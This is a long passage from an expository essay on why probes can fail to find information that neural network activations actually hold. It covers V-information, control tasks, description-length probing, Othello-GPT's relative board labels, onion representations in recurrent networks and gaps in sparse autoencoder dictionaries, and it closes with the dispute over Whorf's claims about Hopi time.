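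- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the type that predicts each token from the ones before it, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and at least one attention head in each block.
- All its components are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but functions with a sharp corner don't.
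- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts have different final activations at their last tokens, with probability one. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is analytic, either it is zero for all weights or its zeros form a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so the set of zeros has no volume and random initial weights fall in it with probability zero. They also show that gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set with no volume, so training doesn't change this result.

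The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately given two tokens the same starting vector. It also applies to activations that are exact real numbers, but computers round them. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 5,000-token prompts than that. Some very long prompts must therefore share their last-token activations. This limit hardly matters for the name of a historical event.

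Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for such collisions among the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then built SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one position at a time, by running the model on candidate tokens until the activations match. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. But SIPIT requires the activations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work.

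*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, but they are when the inputs are restricted to language.

Nikolaou and colleagues infer that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This is true of any property that the prompt determines. But their theorem applies to untrained models as well as trained ones, so we can't use it to infer what a model has learned. It also guarantees only that different prompts produce different activations, not that a property is easy to read from those differences.

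### A bit that logistic regression can't extract

Activations can contain all the information about a property while a standard probe extracts none. For example, suppose two activations are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the property be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The property is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two activations together determine it, so they carry one full bit of information about it, although either activation alone carries none.

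Logistic regression, the usual linear probe for yes-or-no properties, predicts

P(property = 1) = σ(w₁a + w₂b + c)

where a and b are the activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, so that every prediction is 0.5. Raising w₁ improves the prediction for (1, 0) but worsens the one for (1, 1) by the same amount. The same holds for w₂, and the effects of changing c also cancel. No small change helps, and because the loss function of logistic regression is convex, with no separate valleys, no large change helps either. The best logistic regression is the one that ignores its input.

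The linear threshold rule "answer 1 if a + b is more than 0.5" does better, getting three of the four cases right, but no linear threshold gets all four right. A rule that answers 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0 would need c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 for the two cases where the property is 0, and w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 for the other two. Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, which contradicts the sum of the last two, w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0.

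A neural network with two hidden units can compute the property exactly. The first unit outputs a + b, the second outputs the larger of a + b − 1 and zero, and the network subtracts twice the second output from the first.

| a | b | Property | Logistic regression | Best linear threshold | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
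| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| Accuracy | | | 50% (guessing) | 75% | 100% |
| Bits extracted | | | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |

The 0.31 bits come from treating the threshold's output as evidence about the property. When the output is 0, the property is certainly 0. When the output is 1, which happens in three cases out of four, the property is 1 with probability two thirds, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The threshold therefore extracts 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits.

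Logistic regression and the threshold rule are both linear probes, so the claim that no linear probe can find a concept is ambiguous until the researcher specifies how the probe makes and scores its predictions. Linear probes have also failed on trained networks, including one trained on moves in the board game Othello.

### Information relative to a family of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures these differences. They replace Shannon's ideal observer with a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all networks of a given size. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, that any member of V can achieve from X. The V-information is the improvement over predicting without X:

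I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last row of the exclusive-or table gives the V-information for three families. If V contains every predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains the linear predictors that make Gaussian predictions with a fixed variance, V-information equals the best linear R² multiplied by the variance of the target, up to the choice of units. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² scores for dates in Llama-2 were therefore estimates of V-information for a linear family, not of the total information.

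V-information can increase when data is processed, so it doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, but a reader with ordinary computing power can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore increases V-information without adding Shannon information.

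The layers of a language model can make information easier for a probe to read without adding any. The activations at one layer, taken over all tokens, determine those at the next, so the total Shannon information about a date can't increase from layer to layer. Yet the scores of Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes rose through the first half of the model. If the model takes in "Suez crisis" and produces activations along a direction for the 1950s, its weights have turned a name that identifies the date into a form that a simple probe can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that, conversely, a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

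#### What a null result says about the family

A failed probe is evidence, but not direct proof, that V-information is low for the family the probe came from. V-information depends on the best member of the family, and training may not find it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from having limited data, which can in principle allow a firm conclusion about the whole family from a failed probe. The bound gets looser as the family becomes more flexible.

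For linear predictors whose weights, inputs and targets all have length at most 1, 30,000 examples are enough to estimate V-information with an error of at most 0.18, with 90 percent probability. The V-information of this family can't exceed 0.5 in the same units. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about 10 million examples. The actual error is probably much smaller in most cases, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of the data. Still, ruling out decodability by one well-defined family can take a great deal of data.

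### A property that is encoded but that no probe can predict

Making a probe more powerful does not guarantee that it will succeed, although the exclusive-or example might suggest otherwise. Su and Zhang (2026) show why with formal definitions in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. They propose a framework for auditing benchmarks in five layers (observation, representation, decoding, use and behavior), and define two of the properties as follows.

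- A representation φ encodes a state M if I(φ; M) > δ for some δ above zero. This depends only on the representation and the state.
- A family of readouts decodes M from φ if some member of the family predicts M with an expected loss below a tolerance ε. This depends on the representation, the family and the tolerance.

Since δ can be as small as we like, the first definition counts any statistical dependence at all as encoding. Their Proposition 1 then states that encoding does not imply decodability. For the proof, let M follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the representation be M². Knowing M² tells us the size of M exactly, so the representation carries information about M. (Su and Zhang's calculation of the amount mixes two kinds of entropy that can't be subtracted from each other, but the proof needs only an amount above zero.)

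Now take any readout g(M²), however complex. It gives the same answer for M and −M, so the positive and negative contributions to the average of g(M²) × M cancel. The expected squared error is therefore

E[(g(M²) − M)²] = E[g(M²)²] + E[M²] ≥ 1

The error is smallest when g is zero everywhere, which is the same as guessing the mean. No readout has a lower error than this, so M is encoded but not decodable for any tolerance below 1.

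Every possible probe can fail because of the choice of target and score, even when an activation carries information about the concept. Suppose a dataset's events are spread symmetrically around 1975, and an activation stores how many years each event is from 1975 but not whether it came before or after. For the Suez crisis it stores 19, so the year could be 1956 or 1994. If both are equally likely, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 1975, and the same is true for every other event. Any probe trained to predict the year would therefore get an R² of 0 at best, although the activation rules out all but two years. A probe for the distance from 1975 would succeed, and so would a probe that could name two years, if the score gave credit for including the right one.

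Su and Zhang apply their definitions to AeroIntent, a benchmark for recognizing the intent of drones from video. They tried to read out a drone's radial velocity, the rate at which its distance changes, and the best overall correlation on held-out data was 0.08. With only 20 groups of drone recordings, they needed a correlation of about 0.6 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They tested this limit by planting synthetic signals, and their readout detected suitably aligned ones at least as often as predicted but missed orthogonal ones. Their negative result therefore applies only to one family of readouts and to fairly strong signals, and they don't claim that the representation lacks radial velocity.

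### How powerful a probe should be

A null result applies only to the family of probes tested, so using a larger family makes it stronger. Many researchers have resisted this because a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's success is then no evidence about the model, because it shows only that the task is learnable, which was already clear.

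Pimentel and colleagues reply that in terms of mutual information, there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information. That is true, but it seems more like a reason to stop using mutual information as the target of probing than to use the largest possible probe. They come close to saying this themselves when they call on researchers to study "ease of extraction" instead, and grant that simple probes can reveal whether information is arranged so that something downstream can use it.

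The layers after the one being probed give some guidance about which family of probes to choose. The next layer's attention step begins by computing weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does. Its second step is a nonlinear network, usually with thousands of hidden units, that could easily compute an exclusive-or. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the next layer can use. A very large probe, however, may extract information that no later layer could. Even when a probe and the next layer could both extract the information, the model may not use it.

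Larger probes are also harder to train, as Gurnee and Tegmark's results for headlines showed. Using a more powerful family of probes avoids false negatives that occur because a probe is too simple, but it can add false negatives that occur because a probe trained poorly. A negative result is therefore more convincing if linear and nonlinear probes both fail and each has passed a suitable positive control.

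### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much of a probe's score came from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a control task, a second task with random answers. For parts of speech, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task. If "cat" gets tag 17, the answer for "cat" is 17 in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

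They tested probes on ELMo, an influential language model from before transformers became standard. The second task in the table below is to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. This task has its own control task, and its simplest probe is bilinear, meaning the probe multiplies the activations of two words by a matrix of weights.

| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
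|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, there is a strong case for the linear probe because it is almost exactly as accurate as the neural network and much worse at memorizing. For grammatical parents, the neural network is more accurate but has negative selectivity, so a researcher who kept only selective probes would have discarded the more accurate one. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax, and that a nonlinear probe may be preferable in such cases.

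Low selectivity is therefore not evidence that activations fail to encode a concept. Barez and colleagues rightly read it as leaving open whether the probe used spurious features. If part of speech and word identity are both easy to read from the activations, a probe will do well on both the real task and the control task, and the difference will be small. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports such a case. Its prompting method reached 74 percent on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although another test showed the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that, because the control task's labels are random, the representation carries no information that helps with it.

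Measuring selectivity can also prevent a false negative. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a baseline whose context-processing layers had random weights. Neural probes for parts of speech scored 97.0 on the trained layer and 97.1 on the baseline, so training seemed to have added nothing. But linear probes showed a difference in selectivity, which was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the baseline. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the baseline's score depended more on recognizing individual words, which was harder to do from the trained layer.

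#### Controls for dates

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A related problem arises with the names of historical events. Common words appear in both the training and the test data, so a probe that memorizes their random tags in training can score better on the test. But if each event appears only once, memorizing random years for the training events doesn't help with the test events. The control score will then be near zero for any probe, and selectivity will be nearly the same as the ordinary score.

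*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but destroys any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat this control.

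For dates, a researcher could shuffle the years within each type of event, such as battles or album releases. A control probe trained on the shuffled years could learn only differences between types, such as that battles tend to be earlier than albums. Subtracting its score from the original probe's score makes a success more convincing, but it could also produce a false negative. If the model's information about dates consisted mainly of differences between types, the subtraction would remove most of the original probe's score.

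### Measuring description length

Voita and Titov proposed a different guard that sets no fixed limit on a probe's power and charges for complexity instead. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe makes this cheaper, because the sender can use short codes for labels that the probe already considers likely. But the receiver needs the probe as well, so the total cost is

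description length = bits to describe the probe + bits to correct its predictions

An "online" version avoids having to send the probe. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use it to shorten the code for the next, repeating the process until all the labels have been sent. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code. The online code's length is closely related to the area under the probe's learning curve.

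Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Description length, real task | Description length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

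At layer 1 the two accuracies are fairly close, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. Layer 0 is more instructive for negative results because the real tags need far fewer bits than the random ones even though the selectivity is −2.6, which looks like a failure. The probe could learn both sets of tags, and the real ones followed a simpler rule.

Penalizing complexity also makes the method miss regularities, mainly in small datasets. Suppose we have 200 events, half of them from before 1950. Sending the labels without a probe takes 200 bits. If a nonlinear probe predicts every label but takes 300 bits to describe, using it makes the message longer, and the method detects no regularity. With 20,000 events split the same way, the probe would shorten the message from 20,000 bits to about 300. Mutual information limits how much any code can shorten the message,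 but a code that doesn't shorten it doesn't show that the mutual information is zero.

A researcher can avoid relying on a single penalty by reporting results for a range of probes. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) describe Probe-Ably, software that varies the complexity of linear and nonlinear probes and plots accuracy and selectivity at each level. They warn that studies should cover a wide enough range, since smaller representations may reach their best score with simpler probes. If a year probe's score stays at the baseline for simple probes and rises for complex ones, that would suggest either that the activations encode the year nonlinearly or that the complex probes are learning the task themselves. If the score stays at the baseline throughout, the researcher has ruled out many more readouts than with one linear probe, but activations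 that store only the distance from 1975 would produce the same result.

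## Searches that failed because they looked for the wrong thing

The example of activations that store only the distance from 1975 is hypothetical, but published searches have also missed information that a network had. In one, the researchers chose the wrong labels. In another, they assumed the wrong kind of storage, and in a third, they worked from an incomplete list of features.

### The wrong labels

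Othello is a board game for two players, one with black discs and one with white, on a grid of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of the moves gives the square where each disc was placed but not which discs have changed color since.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had eight layers with 512 activations per token. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent afterward. The rate was 0.02 percent for a version trained without any game that began with one particular opening move,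 so memorized games can't explain the result.

A network that predicts legal moves this well probably keeps track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer for each probe, the error rates were:

| | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 25.4% |

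The nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, so they weren't just computing the board from scratch. Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

The linear probes had learned even less than their score suggests. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed disc colors at random would be wrong 23.5 percent of the time, and the linear probes were only about three points better than that.

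Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their linear probes were right at most 75.0 percent of the time with the old labels and up to 99.6 percent with the new ones.

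#### Why the new labels work

Three opening moves show the difference. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White plays C6, which traps the same disc on a diagonal and turns it white. Black then plays D6, which turns it black again.

| Last move | Player to move | C5 | D5 | E4 |
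|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |
| White plays C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| Black plays D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |

The disc on C5 stays black, but it switches between "yours" and "mine" each turn. The disc on D5 changes color with every move, but it is always "yours" because the player who just moved has just captured it.

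Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

color = m × t

Suppose the activations contain m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe can read m directly, but it can't compute the color from m and t, because that is the exclusive-or problem with different numbers. A small neural network can solve that problem, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded. The linear probes could still find empty squares, because those are empty under both sets of labels.

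The labels "mine" and "yours" are no simpler than "black" and "white", and nothing about a set of labels guarantees that a network uses it. If Othello-GPT had stored colors instead, a linear probe would have found black and white easily but failed on "mine" and "yours", because m (mine or yours) is also the product of color and t (whose turn it is).

In this case there was a reason to expect the relative labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that a player can work out the legal moves knowing only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, which are parts of the model's attention step, that attend only to every other move. Such a head can pick out one player's moves without information about that player's color.

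#### How little the old score showed

Garg remeasured all four combinations of labels and probes on Li and colleagues' network. The baseline in the last column predicts each square without computing any flips, using features such as whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago.

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Placement baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.745 | 0.892 | 0.80 |
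| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.81 |

The linear probe for black and white scored lower than the baseline and lower than a purely linear version of the baseline, which reached 0.76. This score alone gives no evidence that Othello-GPT had computed a single flip. With the relative labels, the same kind of probe on the same network closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

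The nonlinear probe's score for black and white is well below the 98 percent that earlier researchers reported. Much of the gap is probably due to Garg's smaller training set, about 4,700 positions per square. The same number of positions was enough for a score of 0.985 with the relative labels. A powerful probe can therefore make up for badly chosen labels, but it may need much more data.

Linear probes still can't read the colors well, so Li and colleagues' negative result was correct, but it doesn't show that the network has no linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", since a person looking at the board would naturally sort the pieces into black and white.

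#### Support for the relative labels

A high score on new labels could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used what the probe had found. They added the probe's directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 with more complicated edits based on nonlinear probes.

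Hazineh and colleagues trained their own Othello models and found nearly the same pattern. Their linear probes reached at most 75.8 percent accuracy on the old labels and 99.5 percent on the new ones. Linear probes for the new labels also worked on a one-layer model, but editing that model's internal board state did not change its moves as predicted. A probe with the right labels can therefore find information that a network encodes but doesn't use.

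Even with the relative labels, a standard linear probe learns separate directions for each of the 64 squares and misses the structure they share. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes probes that recover one set of vectors for squares, another for disc ownership, and a matrix that combines them. Standard probes already decoded each square almost perfectly, so their accuracy gave no reason to look for this structure.

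### The wrong shape

A linear probe looks for a direction in the activations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that store information by magnitude instead, so the same direction means different things at different magnitudes.

They studied gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single list of numbers called the state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. After reading, the network's only record of the tokens is its state, so a network that repeats the sequence correctly must have the sequence in its state, even if no probe finds it.

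Networks with 64 numbers in their state repeated 97 percent of sequences exactly. Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. They tested these directions by copying the values along them from one run into another and checking whether the right tokens changed. The test succeeded 100 percent of the time in networks with 1,024 numbers, but never in those with 64. They then tried directions for pairs of neighboring tokens, which worked 54 percent of the time in networks with 128 numbers but only 1 percent in those with 64.

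The clue came from the gates, the parts of the network that control how much of each new token enters the state. In the small networks the gates closed gradually and all together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version in which the state is

state = x₁ + 0.4 x₂ + 0.16 x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the vector for the first token, x₂ for the second, and so on. To read the sequence, the network finds the token that dominates the state, outputs it, subtracts it from the state, and repeats with what is left. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

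A smaller invented example shows why linear probes fail. Suppose there are only two tokens, a and b, and every sequence has three of them. The total amount of a in the state then identifies the sequence:

| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of a | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

The first token is "a" whenever the amount is at least 1, so a linear probe can read it with one threshold. The third token switches between "b" and "a" at every step along the row. The best single threshold gets only five of the eight sequences right, and a perfect probe would have to switch seven times. The number of switches roughly doubles with each position, reaching 511 for the ninth token. A neural network could represent that function, but learning it from examples would be very hard.

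Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the networks with 64 numbers. To check their methods, they also trained same-sized networks that don't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network can't peel off the layers, so it has to store the tokens differently.

| Probe | Ordinary network | Network without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
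| Neural network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Designed for onions | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The standard probes passed what looks like an excellent positive control, with the same task, the same size of network and the same tokens, and still missed nearly everything in the ordinary network. Using a nonlinear probe didn't help either. (These seem to be scores for whole sequences, so the standard probes may have read the first token or two correctly.)

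It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The onion representation was the only solution in the smallest networks, while the larger ones stored tokens in separate directions. The onion representation suits only tasks that need the tokens in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar representations could arise in transformers but did not test this.

#### Later work on magnitude and recurrent states

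*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists published counterexamples to the claim that networks store all features as directions. They include circles for days of the week, spirals for numbers, and "onion" representations, which are the only ones listed that distinguish features by magnitude rather than direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports evidence that the magnitude of a transformer's activations carries information about how deeply a word is nested in the grammar of its sentence. The paper calls this a working hypothesis and limits it to transformers with one common type of normalization.

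Researchers have also had trouble reading the states of Mamba models, newer language models that carry a state from token to token, as gated recurrent networks do. *Lost in State Space* (2026) describes probes on the raw states of a small Mamba model that did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The states for different texts pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means identical directions. The paper attributes the failure mainly to this geometry. It also reports that the model's output step preserves information that a linear probe can't get from the raw state.

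In other cases the recurrent state is a better place to look than the residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compared readouts from the two. The best readout from the state recovered more on five of six task families for the original Mamba, and on all six for Mamba-2. Searching only the residual stream would have underestimated what these models had stored.

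These results bear on *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), which uses low probe scores to explain why Mamba models fail to retrieve facts from a text. Linear probes read a person's profession from the model's state less accurately in a harder version of the task than in an easier one. The paper concludes that the model stores the profession badly, rather than storing it well and failing to retrieve it. The comparison makes this conclusion more convincing than a single low score would, especially because the model's own accuracy was also lower in the harder version. But the model might store the profession less linearly in that version, and linear probes alone can't rule that out.

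### An incomplete dictionary

Researchers who don't want to choose labels in advance can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of features from the activations themselves. It approximates each list of activations h as a sum of dictionary directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … and the constant b are the same for every text. The amounts f₁, f₂, … depend on the text, and most are zero. Training typically minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total amount of active features. People then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

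Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model began writing about the bridge. The model could also list London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only some of them. If they had treated the features they found as a complete list of the model's concepts, they would have concluded that it lacked concepts for places it could name.

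A dictionary tends to leave out rare things, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a feature for one borough would reduce the squared error by 4 each time the borough comes up, which happens once in a million tokens. The average reduction is 0.000004 per token. A feature for punctuation might reduce the error by only 0.1 each time, but if it is useful once in a thousand tokens, the average reduction is 0.0001, or 25 times as much. A dictionary with room for only one of these features will have a lower average error with the punctuation feature. So whether a concept gets its own feature depends not only on what the model represents, but also on how often the concept appears in the autoencoder's training text and how many features the dictionary has room for.

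A missing feature has at least two other possible explanations. The dictionary might represent a borough with several features that are active together, such as one for London and others for a part of the city and for local government. Or the information might be in a different layer. Just before a model writes a borough's name, its final activations must favor that name under the linear map that produces the output. But Anthropic's researchers trained their dictionary on an intermediate layer, where the activations may not yet favor one name. A linear probe trained on labeled mentions of the missing boroughs could help decide between these explanations, since it doesn't need the dictionary to have a feature for each borough.

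The model may also represent rare things differently. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, included in Lee and colleagues' survey, found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Rarity could therefore cause both a gap in the dictionary and a difference in how the model represents a concept, and a missing feature doesn't show which one is responsible.

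A search of Othello-GPT also relied on an incomplete list, this time of rules instead of directions. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe individual neurons with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees explained 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7. They suggest that the other 1,135 probably take part in more distributed computations. But they limited each tree to four questions in a row and acknowledge that it could miss a rule with five conditions, so some of these neurons may follow rules too long for the trees.

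### When to stop widening the search

The searches in Othello-GPT and the small recurrent networks both failed at first and then succeeded. But if researchers respond to every failed probe by suggesting another layer, another set of labels or another shape, no result could count against the claim that a model represents a concept.

Widening a search also makes its successes less convincing. A researcher who tries 20 independent searches, each with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A very broad search might have a power of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.9. Success would then multiply the odds that the concept is present by only 1.1. Failure would divide them by 10, but would rarely happen. A search that includes every possible look-up table can't fail, even on an untrained network.

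A broad search can also succeed without identifying how a network stores the information. Csordás and colleagues designed a probe for onion representations, but it scored 0.96 on the networks without feedback, which can't use such representations. Their onion-based edits also worked 94 percent of the time on the largest networks, which store tokens in separate directions.

Freedom to choose the labels causes a similar problem. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Both descriptions are reasonable. But if researchers could define a feature as whatever a given direction measures, every direction would represent something and no linear probe could fail. The labels therefore have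 to come from outside the activations, for instance from the rules of the task.

Lee and colleagues show how this affects claims about linear representation. The strong claim that networks store all their features as directions is testable, and the onion representation is evidence against it. The weak claim that they store some features this way is very hard to refute, because it allows any number of exceptions. Lee and colleagues argue that such claims are well defined only when researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of linear hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. For example, if two representations count as the same whenever one can be reversibly transformed into the other, a failed linear probe is no evidence that the feature is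 absent, because the probe would have succeeded on some transformed version of the activations.

These problems suggest a stopping rule. Before seeing any scores, researchers should list the layers, tokens, labels, datasets and kinds of probe they will try, and the baseline a probe has to beat. Garg similarly advises stating the comparison in advance. If every search on the list fails, and each had enough power to detect the property, researchers should accept that the property is probably absent in the forms they listed.

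Researchers should extend the list of forms they search for only if they have a reason besides the failure itself. For Othello-GPT, nonlinear probes had already succeeded, and the game's rules treat the two colors alike. The reason was much stronger for the small recurrent networks, which could not have repeated the sequences unless their state contained them.

Each extension should also make a prediction that could be false. The relative labels predicted how Othello-GPT's moves would change when Nanda and colleagues edited the activations. The onion hypothesis predicted that the scale of each edit had to depend on the token's position. When Csordás and colleagues held constant the terms that set those scales, accuracy fell from 87 to 21 percent. The suggestion that a model stores the year "in some form nobody has tried" predicts nothing, so it isn't a good reason to keep searching.

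Researchers often have less reason to keep searching for dates in a transformer than they had to keep searching in the recurrent networks. A correct answer shows that the model had the information somewhere, but not necessarily at the layer and token they probed, because attention can collect information from any earlier token. If the probe fails and the model also gets the dates wrong, there is no success to explain, and anyone who still thinks the model stores them should have to say in what form and how to test for it. This rule will sometimes lead researchers to stop too early. If a network had stored a sequence as an onion but never had to repeat it, nobody would have had much reason to inspect its gates, and the failed linear and neural probes would have been taken as evidence that the sequence wasn't there.

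## The dispute over whether the Hopi have a concept of time

In the 1930s, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf studied the language of the Hopi, a Native American people of northeastern Arizona, and reported that nothing in it referred to time. Popular writers turned this into the claim that the Hopi have no concept of time. Malotki (1983) replied with *Hopi Time*, 677 pages on how Hopi speakers talk about time. Much of the disagreement since then has been about what Whorf originally claimed.

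### What Whorf claimed

Whorf's strongest statements come from *An American Indian Model of the Universe* (1950), an essay he wrote around 1936 that appeared nine years after his death. In it, he made one claim about the Hopi language and another about its speakers.

Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote that, after long study, he had found nothing in the vocabulary or grammar of Hopi that directly expresses "what we call time". He said the same about duration and about the past, the present and the future. He concluded that the language contains no reference to time, "either explicit or implicit".

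Whorf made a narrower claim about speakers. He wrote that someone who knows only the Hopi language and culture lacks any general notion of time as a "smooth flowing continuum" in which everything in the universe moves at the same rate from the future through the present into the past. A person could lack this notion and still know that planting comes before harvest. In a 1964 book on American culture, John Greenway joked that "the Hopi have no concept of time", which is a much broader claim.

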